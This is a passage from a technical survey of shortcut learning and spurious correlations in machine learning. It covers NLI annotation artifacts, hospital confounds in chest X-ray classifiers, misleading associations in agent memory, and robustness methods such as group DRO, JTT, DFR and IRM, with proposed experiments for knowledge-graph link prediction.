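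They report that leaving the paths in inflates the MRR by at least 30% and Hits@k by 16%. Here the confounders are identifiable events, so we know what the method removed. But removing paths also leaves less training data, which could lower the score by itself. Deleting an equal number of other links would show how large this effect is.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*, studied networks that classify nodes. They started with artificial graphs in which a node's label depended on the structure around it, such as a cycle, and gradually relabelled nodes to differ from their neighbours. On one dataset, GCN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 54.5% as the share of links between differently labelled nodes rose from 10% to 50%. An explanation tool showed that the network still relied on the cycles when it made wrong predictions.

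Wang and colleagues conclude that recurring structures act as shortcuts in such graphs, and they propose a network that separates these shortcuts from the true causes. But relabelling nodes, as their experiment did, also weakens the link between structure and label, so another possible explanation for the results is that any model had less to learn.

### An experiment for link prediction

Researchers could also test CausE by planting a shortcut in a knowledge graph. They could select people from 20 countries whose nationality can be inferred from other facts in the graph, then add an artificial relation, has_tag, with one tag for each country. The tag would match the nationality for 90% of the people whose nationality is in the training data. It would match at the same rate for half of the test people, as on an ordinary benchmark. The other half would get random tags, which would match 5%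 of the time.

A model that used only the tag would score about 90% on the first half of the test and 5% on the second, while a model that had learned the intended rule would do equally well on both. Wrong answers would also help identify a model that relied on tags, because it would often name the country that the tag stood for.

The test must measure whether the tag affects predictions of nationality. Looking for the tag in the causal vectors would not be enough, because has_tag queries require that information, and for them the tag is the correct answer, not a shortcut.

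The experiment should compare CausE, over several runs, with an ordinary model that has the same number of parameters, type of loss and amount of tuning. A third model could add the confounder vectors of randomly chosen entities, as the adjustment formula suggests. As a control, all three should also train on a copy of the graph in which every tag is random, because an improvement there can't come from removing the shortcut.

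False triples need a similar test. Researchers could record Greece as the nationality of 10% of the people born in Lyon, then count how often each model predicts Greece for other people born there. Comparing these results with those from a graph with the same number of randomly placed errors would show whether CausE handles systematic errors as well as random ones.

It would support CausE's central claim if the model clearly beat the ordinary one on the people with random tags and by much less in the control. If the gain were the same in both, it would more likely come from something else, such as better optimisation.

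## How shortcuts were found in image and text classifiers

Planting a shortcut works only when researchers already know which one to test for. In an ordinary dataset, they first have to find it, and researchers studying text and image classifiers have developed several ways to do so. Some methods show only that the data permit a shortcut, as the PageRank baseline did for inductive graphs. Others change the input or the training data to test whether a model uses one.

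### Hiding half of the input

Natural language inference is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" follows from it and "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because it might be true or false. These examples come from the instructions for SNLI, a large 2015 dataset for which crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind.

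Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, its accuracy should have been close to the 34.3% achieved by always choosing the most common label, but it was 67.0%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

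The workers' writing habits had revealed the labels. They often contradicted a premise with words such as "nobody" or "never". For neutral hypotheses, they tended to add a cause or purpose, which made the sentences longer. For entailed ones, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal".

Gururangan and colleagues then retrained three leading inference models, which took both sentences as input. The best scored 87.6% on the MultiNLI questions that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 64.1% on the rest. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. That is plausible, but hypotheses without an obvious cue may also be harder to judge for other reasons. A high score on a partial-input test proves that the data permit a shortcut, but a model with the full input may not use it. A low score doesn't prove that the data contain no shortcuts,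 since a stronger classifier might find cues that a weak one misses.

The problem also occurs in datasets written by language models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers had high accuracy on such datasets.

Testing language models adds a complication, because they may have memorised the benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They deleted every noun from the test sentences, which makes many of them impossible for people to judge, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

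$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{changed}} - c}{s_{\text{original}} - c}$$

Here s is accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. With three labels, a model that falls from 90% to 70% keeps 65% of its above-chance accuracy. The seven language models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of theirs on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both, 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI.

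The researchers then tested the models on new sentence pairs whose premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Of these pairs, 168 imitated MultiNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known cues.

| Words left in the sentences | Kept on MultiNLI-style pairs | Kept on pairs without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| All except nouns | 50% to 75% | 37% to 57% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 42% to 59% | 62% to 74% |

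The MultiNLI-style pairs lost their advantage when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removes words such as "not" and "never". Memorisation can't explain this, because none of the models could have seen the pairs. However, the two sets differ in more than their cues. For example, the hypotheses without cues are longer.

The same models scored 93% to 98% on the complete pairs without cues. They evidently rely on cue words when the rest of a sentence is missing but can classify complete pairs without them.

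A model can also do well on partial input because it has already learned the relevant facts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions about biomedicine, and the models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance AUC. On the three most recent test sets, a classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models most likely relied on biology they had already learned rather than on the wording of the questions.

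### Examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer

A more direct test uses examples on which the suspected shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models label a hypothesis as following from the premise whenever the premise contains all its words. They also suspected two narrower versions of this rule, one for unbroken sequences of words and one for complete grammatical units. To build a test set called HANS, they wrote 30 sentence templates, including 15 for which the rules give the wrong answer, and generated 1,000 examples from each.

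The table shows the accuracy of BERT, then one of the best language models, after training on MultiNLI. Guessing would give 50%.

| Rule | Example where it fails | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Unbroken sequence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
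| Grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On HANS, its separate scores for the six groups show that it nearly always answered "follows". This pattern isn't visible in its 55% average, which is close to what random guessing would score.

Training on MultiNLI did little to prevent BERT from learning the word-overlap rule, because 2,158 training examples support the rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could get these right by adding a second shortcut about negation.

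McCoy and colleagues checked whether the test was too hard. Crowd workers answered 76% correctly, and did about equally well whether the rule was right (75%) or wrong (77%). BERT also passed the test after training on similar examples, so the network could make the distinction.

Errors on counterexamples show that a model doesn't follow the intended rule, and a consistent pattern in those errors suggests which shortcut it follows instead. But several similar shortcuts may produce the same errors, and researchers can only write counterexamples to a shortcut they already suspect.

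*UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for shortcuts by generating candidates and testing them statistically. Unlike a search limited to single words associated with a label, it can find combined cues, such as the relative lengths of the two sentences. BERT with ordinary training scored only 9.5% on the HANS cases where word overlap is misleading. Training it to discount the shortcuts UNMASK found raised the score to 54.3%, compared with 40.1% using the single-word search. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the UNMASK result has a standard deviation of 19 points over three runs and the single-word method was run only once.

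Word overlap is still a problem in newer benchmarks. In *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, a model reads a paragraph and decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The true and false statements always repeat or negate something in the paragraph, and a simple overlap rule scores 71.8%. On questions where the rule can't help, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 88.8% to 83.2% and GPT-4o's from 65.6% to 55.1%. These questions may be harder in other ways, but GPT-5.5 clearly depended less than GPT-4o on whatever made the other questions easy.

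Some dataset builders now run such a rule before they publish. For the hard version of *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, filtering cut the F1 score of a word-overlap rule from 57.0% to 39.7%. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models did better on datasets with more word overlap, but comparing scores across datasets is weaker evidence because the datasets may differ in many other ways.

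### X-rays from another hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested image networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's hospitals.

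The 0.931 was also higher than the network's AUC within Mount Sinai (0.805) or within the NIH (0.733). It could score higher on the combined images because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other images. The formula for EdgeBank's AUC applies here too. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any of them, gives

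$$\text{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.92 - 0.20}{2} = 0.86$$

which matches the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

A drop at a new hospital can have other causes, such as different standards for recording a disease. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which only the pneumonia rates changed. They selected 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, kept the overall rate at 5%, and varied how the cases were divided:

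| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks scored higher on images from the two hospitals they were trained on, but no higher on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that they used the hospital as a shortcut. How much their scores fell in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the images from there showed pneumonia.

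Early COVID-19 datasets had an even stronger shortcut. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated a common design in which all the positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and all the negative ones came from the NIH. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Networks trained on these images lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain. Using simpler networks didn't help, and neither did counting only the Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

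DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at a new hospital can also miss shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at both familiar and new hospitals. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut without losing accuracy. Some of the performance that the networks kept when tested in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts too.

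Researchers can also search a dataset for particular cues before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, used networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a network can separate positive images from negative ones, the property it detects is a possible shortcut. Both properties separated the images in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but neither did in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. This search would not reveal cues it didn't test for, such as text on the film.

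### Maps of important pixels

An attribution map, also called a saliency map, estimates how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which compares an image x with reference images x′ from the training data. The contribution of pixel i is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where f is the network's output, and the derivative is taken at a random point between the two images. The average runs over many reference images and points.

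Suppose a simple model adds three times the brightness of a text marker to the brightness of the lungs. In one X-ray, the marker's brightness is 1 and the lungs' is 0.8, while the averages in the reference images are 0.1 and 0.5. The marker contributes 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 and the lungs contribute 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the map would show the marker brightly and the lungs faintly.

The COVID-19 networks' maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the image corners or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap divided the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. According to the published p-values, none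 had a larger effect than the letters on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one.

The map suggested where to look, and the swap showed that the network used the marker in these images. The researchers also trained networks to make positive images look negative and negative ones look positive. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the altered images typically fooled the original classifiers. This test is less informative than the swap because it changed the lungs as well as the markers, so the result alone can't show which of them mattered.

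Maps can miss a shortcut that is spread over the whole image. Zech and colleagues divided X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty. No region has to stand out on a map when so many carry the same information. Editing a single region might not reveal the shortcut either, because the hospital could still be identified from the others.

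A map also shows where a cue is but not what it is. One of Zech and colleagues' networks distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its ward patients with 100% accuracy. The emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images. A map that highlighted the lungs could have looked reassuring even if the network was responding to the reversed colours. DeGrave gave a similar example to the University of Washington's computer science school, the Allen School (2021). A network might infer from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and predict COVID-19 because the disease is more common in older people.

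Janizek added that a network may appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only after looking at many. The choice of explanation tool also matters, as the conflicting results for protein–ligand networks showed.

### Naming the relation between two objects

Scene-graph generation is the image task closest to link prediction. A model identifies the objects in a picture and describes their relations as triples, such as (person, sitting on, chair).

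The names of two objects in an image are often enough to predict the relation between them. A frequency baseline, like a hypothesis-only classifier, tests the data rather than the image model. It counts how often each relation links each pair of object types in the training data, then always predicts the most common one for that pair. If 70 of 100 man–horse pairs are "riding", 20 are "next to" and 10 are "feeding", it predicts "riding" every time. Using only the object names, it would be right for about 70% of similar test pictures, but wrong for every picture of a man feeding a horse.

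Some relations are common whatever the objects are. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reverse Causal Framework to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, report that "on" makes up 34.8% of the relations in a standard dataset, so a rule that always answers "on" would find that share of them. Researchers also report mean recall, which is the average of the shares found for each type of relation. With 50 types, the same rule would have a mean recall of only 2%.

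Sun and colleagues found that models often replace a rare, specific relation such as "covered in" with a common, general one such as "on". They attribute this to the unequal frequencies of relations and to the usual two-stage design, in which one network detects the objects and is then frozen, and a second learns to classify relations from the first network's features. They argue that because these features come from whole images, other relations in a picture can influence the prediction for a given pair of objects.

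In causal notation, the usual design is image → features → prediction. The method reverses the second arrow, giving image → features ← prediction, which makes the image and the prediction independent. In practice, it uses the results of each training step to choose which relation examples to train on next, and discards some pairs with no labelled relation.

The method achieved the best mean recall of the approaches compared, so it evidently helps with rare relations. But choosing examples differently could help with them even if the causal account is wrong. The account also has a gap, because image and prediction are independent in the reversed diagram only if the features are unknown, and the classifier receives the features as its input. A more direct test would keep the same two objects and change only the relation between them, for example by using pictures of men riding horses and pictures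 of men feeding them.

### Replacing an object in the picture

*Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses edited photographs to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model may miss a pair of skis under a bear's paw because skis usually appear with people. Starting from 757 photographs, the researchers used an image generator to replace one object at a time with something that rarely appears in that setting, producing 1,387 edited images.

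They then asked about objects still in the picture and about absent objects that often accompany the removed one. Kimi-VL-A3B's accuracy on the remaining objects fell from 91.0% to 85.6%. On the absent objects, it rose from 75.2% to 85.4%, which suggests that the removed object had been causing the model to report things that weren't there. This effect varied widely between models, and LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on absent objects rose by only 0.2 points.

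Both changes in Kimi-VL's accuracy could also occur if edited images made the model answer "no" more often. Xu and colleagues discarded poor edits by hand and checked that the new objects were recognisable, but neither step rules this out. Replacing an object with another of the same kind would provide a control, much as the random patches did for the X-ray markers.

### Spurious correlations in an agent's memory

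Agents based on language models often save records of past tasks and retrieve them later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) introduced a benchmark for spurious correlations in these memories. It covers household tasks, science experiments, long conversations and online shopping, and distinguishes three ways in which a misleading association can arise:

- **A recorded common cause.** If the task is to heat food, the agent retrieves memories that mention a microwave, and going to the microwave is also the right action. The agent may learn to go there whenever a memory mentions one.
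- **An unrecorded common cause.** A user's unstated preference might affect both what the agent saves and which action is right.
- **Selective storage.** Suppose an agent saves a task if it succeeded or if the user praised it. Every saved task without praise was then a success, so praise and success are related in memory even if they were independent in reality.

The researchers tested four memory systems with three language models. Every system improved accuracy on the original tasks, but also made the agents more likely to act on misleading associations of all three kinds. The same matching process retrieves both useful and misleading records, so retrieving fewer records would lose some of the benefit. Unrecorded causes produced the most errors on most of the tasks. In long conversations, memory systems that store links between records had more trouble with recorded causes, because repeated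 coincidences strengthened the links.

One misleading record could also affect several later decisions. The agent saves the results of its own actions, so a mistake can become evidence for repeating it, just as a false "dollar" entry in a knowledge graph strengthens the next model's bias.

The comparison with agents that have no memory shows that stored records can increase these errors, but it removes all the retrieved records at once. Replacing only the misleading record with a neutral one of the same length would isolate its effect. The labels are also uncertain, because an algorithm assigns them using a causal diagram based mainly on the order of events. When the algorithm finds no recorded cause for an association, it classifies the cause as unrecorded, so some errors in that category may come from causes that the diagram missed.

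## Training methods that reduce shortcut use in classifiers

Once researchers know which shortcut a classifier uses, they can change how they train it. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset on which many researchers test such methods. Each image shows a bird cut out of a photograph and pasted onto a picture of a forest, a lake or the sea. The classifier must tell waterbirds, such as gulls, from landbirds. The background is a planted shortcut, since 95% of the training images of each type have the matching background, water for waterbirds and land for landbirds.

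| Group | Training images | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 72.6% |

The accuracies come from *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021). Weighted by group size, they average 97.3%, even though the network misclassifies more than a quarter of waterbirds on land. Even a network that used only the background would average 95%. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which here is 72.6%.

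Sagawa and colleagues' own network, trained with standard settings, had the same average accuracy but got only 60.0% of waterbirds on land right. It classified every training image correctly, so it must have memorised many of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land instead of learning a rule that worked on new ones.

### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

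$$\min_\theta \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, n is the number of images in group g, and ℓ is the loss on one image. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it exponentially with the group's loss. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, and one has a loss of 2 while the others have 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, ten updates at those losses would raise the high-loss group's weight from 25% to 69%.

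The group DRO objective has little effect once a network fits every training image, because the largest group loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%. On CelebA, where a network must recognise blond hair and can use gender as a shortcut, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%.

Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large network weights 10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds, so that the network could no longer fit every example. Ordinary training fit the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and its worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Because small groups are easier to overfit, they also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group.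 Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, and further tuning brought it to 91.4%.

A simpler alternative is to give every group the same fixed influence. This reached 88.0% on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, with groups based on the label and the presence of negation words, it scored 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but the labels don't have to be exact. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in the group labels with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender and 37.8% for ordinary training.

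### Giving more weight to a first model's errors

Liu and colleagues' method, called JTT after the paper's title, does without group labels in training. It trains a first network for a limited time and collects the training images that this network gets wrong. A second network then trains with those errors, the set E, counted λ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

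Training of the first network has to stop early, or the network would memorise the exceptions and there would be no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice (JTT) raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%.

The error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set. By our calculation from the published figures, about half of it was waterbirds on water, whose background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network misclassified these because only 23% of the training images show waterbirds. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7%. JTT therefore corrects for the rarity of waterbirds as well as for the background.

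JTT still depends on group labels for choosing its settings, such as when to stop training the first network. Liu and colleagues normally chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5%. Using a tenth of the validation set, 119 labelled images, kept it at 86.9%, but with half that number it fell to 76.0%.

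### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked whether an ordinary network learns to recognise the birds at all. They tested trained networks on birds against a plain grey background:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, normal test images | Worst group, grey background |
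|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Without a misleading background, all three networks classified the birds about equally well. Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background had features that distinguished the two types.

The last layer of such a network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and another is +1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 1 for the bird and 1.5 for the background, a waterbird on land scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the network classifies it as a landbird. Reducing the background's weight to 0.2 raises the score to 0.8, which corrects the classification without changing the features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a real network's scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of a score for the bird and a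 score for the background.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) freezes everything except the last layer, then refits that layer by logistic regression on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

| Method | Use of group labels | Average | Worst group | Worst group, ordinary training in the same study |
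|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal influence for each group | Training and tuning | 95.1% | 88.0% | 63.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and tuning | 93.5% | 91.4% | 63.7% |
| JTT | Tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| DFR | Refitting and tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 74.9% |

The last column varies by 11 percentage points, so DFR's small lead over group DRO means little. DFR also had better data for correcting the shortcut. The validation set splits each type of bird equally between land and water, so it has well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

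The networks had also been pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned some of the bird features there. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without pre-training, using images that join a digit to a second picture, like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, refitting recovered the second picture's feature almost completely. It worked much less well when the digit always matched the label and the second picture was a car or truck. Refitting thus works only if the network has learned the intended feature, which a strong enough shortcut can prevent.

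Refitting the last layer is also less effective against some shortcuts because they affect all the features. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture more than shape. When the two conflicted, an ordinary network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

### Looking for rules that hold in several environments

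*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) uses the example of a classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference suggests that grass is an unreliable cue, but pooling the photographs hides that difference. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the two collections separate as "environments" and searches for features whose relation to the label is the same in each.

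In the practical version, the network Φ minimises

$$\sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \Big( \frac{\partial R^e(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \Big)^2 \Big]$$

where R is the average loss in environment e, w is a number that multiplies the network's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if no environment would benefit from making the predictions more or less confident.

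Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on red and green handwritten digits. The digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour gives the right label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A network that predicts from colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first training environment and underconfident in the second, so the slopes in the penalty are about +0.09 and −0.09. A network that predicts from shape with 75% confidence has a slope of zero in both.

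A network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 17.1% in the test environment, while one trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM) scored 66.9%. A network trained on grey digits, which could not use colour, scored 73.0%.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO, on seven image datasets. The comparison used 45,900 trained networks and the same tuning effort for every method. Each network was tested on an environment missing from its training data, such as sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. With settings chosen on held-out images from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best specialised method averaged 67.2%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%.

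IRM had no advantage on the coloured digits either, averaging 51.8% accuracy across the three possible test environments, against 52.0% for ordinary training. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using images from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. The choice of settings probably mattered because a network that uses colour does better on the training environments, so tuning on them favours settings that leave the shortcut in place. JTT had the same problem when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy.

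This comparison doesn't overturn the Waterbirds results, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used whole environments as the groups for group DRO. A group such as "cartoons" doesn't isolate the images on which a shortcut fails. The Waterbirds groups do isolate those images, which gave group DRO much better information about the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues tuned ordinary training on Waterbirds over a wide range of settings and still got only 63.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO.

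### Results without group labels

*ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that many methods described as needing no group labels still use them for tuning. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists JTT and DFR as methods that need group labels for validation.

Some newer methods don't need group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports consistently better worst-group accuracy than JTT with no group labels in either training or validation. Another option is to estimate the group labels with software. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared several correction methods using true labels and labels generated by SpRAy. On some datasets, SpRAy's labels were too poor to use. On others, one method's results differed by more than ten percentage points between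 the two kinds of label, though SpRAy's labels occasionally worked better than the true ones.

Shortcuts that hold for every training example remain difficult to overcome. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports results for Learning from Failure, which also upweights a first model's errors. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 79.1% on the usual Waterbirds data to 61.5% when every training background matched the bird. Ordinary training fell from 64.9% to 46.4%. With a perfect match, there are no exceptions to upweight, so the method's remaining advantage over ordinary training must come from something else.

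Methods that use group labels have improved slowly by this measure. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports 91.2% on Waterbirds, the best result in its comparison, but group DRO achieved about the same in 2019.

### Several shortcuts at once

UrbanCars is a harder dataset with two planted shortcuts. A network must tell urban cars from country cars, but the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, usually match the type of car. Reducing the network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on the other, which researchers call the Whac-A-Mole effect.

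*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a linear model to show how removing one shortcut can expose an error caused by another. In the model, each feature raises or lowers the score for a label. Suppose the car has a weight of 2, the background 2.5 and the object 1. For an urban car on a country road next to a traffic light, the score is 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 0.5, which gives the correct label. If training removes the object's weight, the score falls to −0.5 and the model gets the car wrong, because the traffic light no longer offsets the background.

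The worst group, where both shortcuts are wrong, improves from −1.5 to −0.5 but is still misclassified. In Alavi's model, correcting more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can harm other groups. Experiments with deep networks on four planted shortcuts showed the same general pattern.

Alavi's own method edits images to change a suspected shortcut and trains the network to give the same answer for both versions. With a library of exact edits, it beat methods that use group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With automatically generated edits, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. An edit that accidentally changes the bird or car can be harmful. In a simulation with otherwise perfect data, one such edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

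### Large pre-trained models

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested methods that correct the features of CLIP, a model pre-trained on pairs of images and captions, without changing the model itself. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.71% on UrbanCars. Three methods that ask a language model to name likely shortcuts reduced this to between 3.23% and 11.29%.

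Two of these methods improved when given the true shortcuts, but still reached only 17.74% and 20.97%. Mertia and colleagues suggest that CLIP's features encode background and object in overlapping directions, so removing one leaves part of the other. Removing both may also delete information about the car.

Their own method, which needs no description of the shortcut, separates images that CLIP represents similarly but that belong to different classes. They report a worst-group accuracy of 81.18%. This figure needs checking because it is identical to the ordinary classifier's overall accuracy. It would also mean 50.3 correct images out of 62, whereas the other worst-group scores correspond to whole numbers of images (24 of 62 is 38.71%).

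Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models that match images to text, with no further training. The table shows how closely performance followed model size and the amount of training data, as rank correlations:

| Test | Model size | Training data |
|---|---|---|
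| ImageNet, overall accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| CelebA (one shortcut), worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars (two shortcuts), worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 |

Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, on UrbanCars. Models trained on carefully filtered data tended to do better, but models trained on different datasets often differed in design too.

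*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about images and found that they frequently relied on spurious correlations. Additional training on artificial examples improved their answers, even for correlations not included in that training, but lowered their overall performance.

### What a transfer to link prediction would take

In link prediction, if a relation has a default answer, its facts can naturally be grouped by whether that answer is right. For the currency of film budgets in FB15k-237, the training data has 1,164 films with budgets in dollars and 46 with budgets in other currencies. These exceptions are 3.8% of the total, close to the 5% in Waterbirds. The groups need no extra labelling because the currency determines them.

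The drawback of that convenience is that group DRO could reduce the worst-group loss without teaching the model anything about individual films. The model described earlier gives the dollar a probability of 96.2% for every film, so its loss on the exceptions, the worst group, is 3.27. Lowering that probability to 50% for every film would cut this loss to 0.69.

Counting each exception about 25 times (1,164/46) has a similar effect. In the earlier example with 20 Indian exceptions and 10 Indian dollar films, the odds against the dollar for an Indian film would rise from 2:1 to about 50:1. Dividing the odds by 25 afterwards would restore the right confidence. The extra weight is useful only if it makes the model learn about countries when it would otherwise have ignored them.

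Errors in the graph would gain the same weight. A false record of a budget in pounds would count as much as 25 correct dollar records, and JTT would probably select it because the first model got it wrong. Methods that give doubtful triples less weight would do the opposite.

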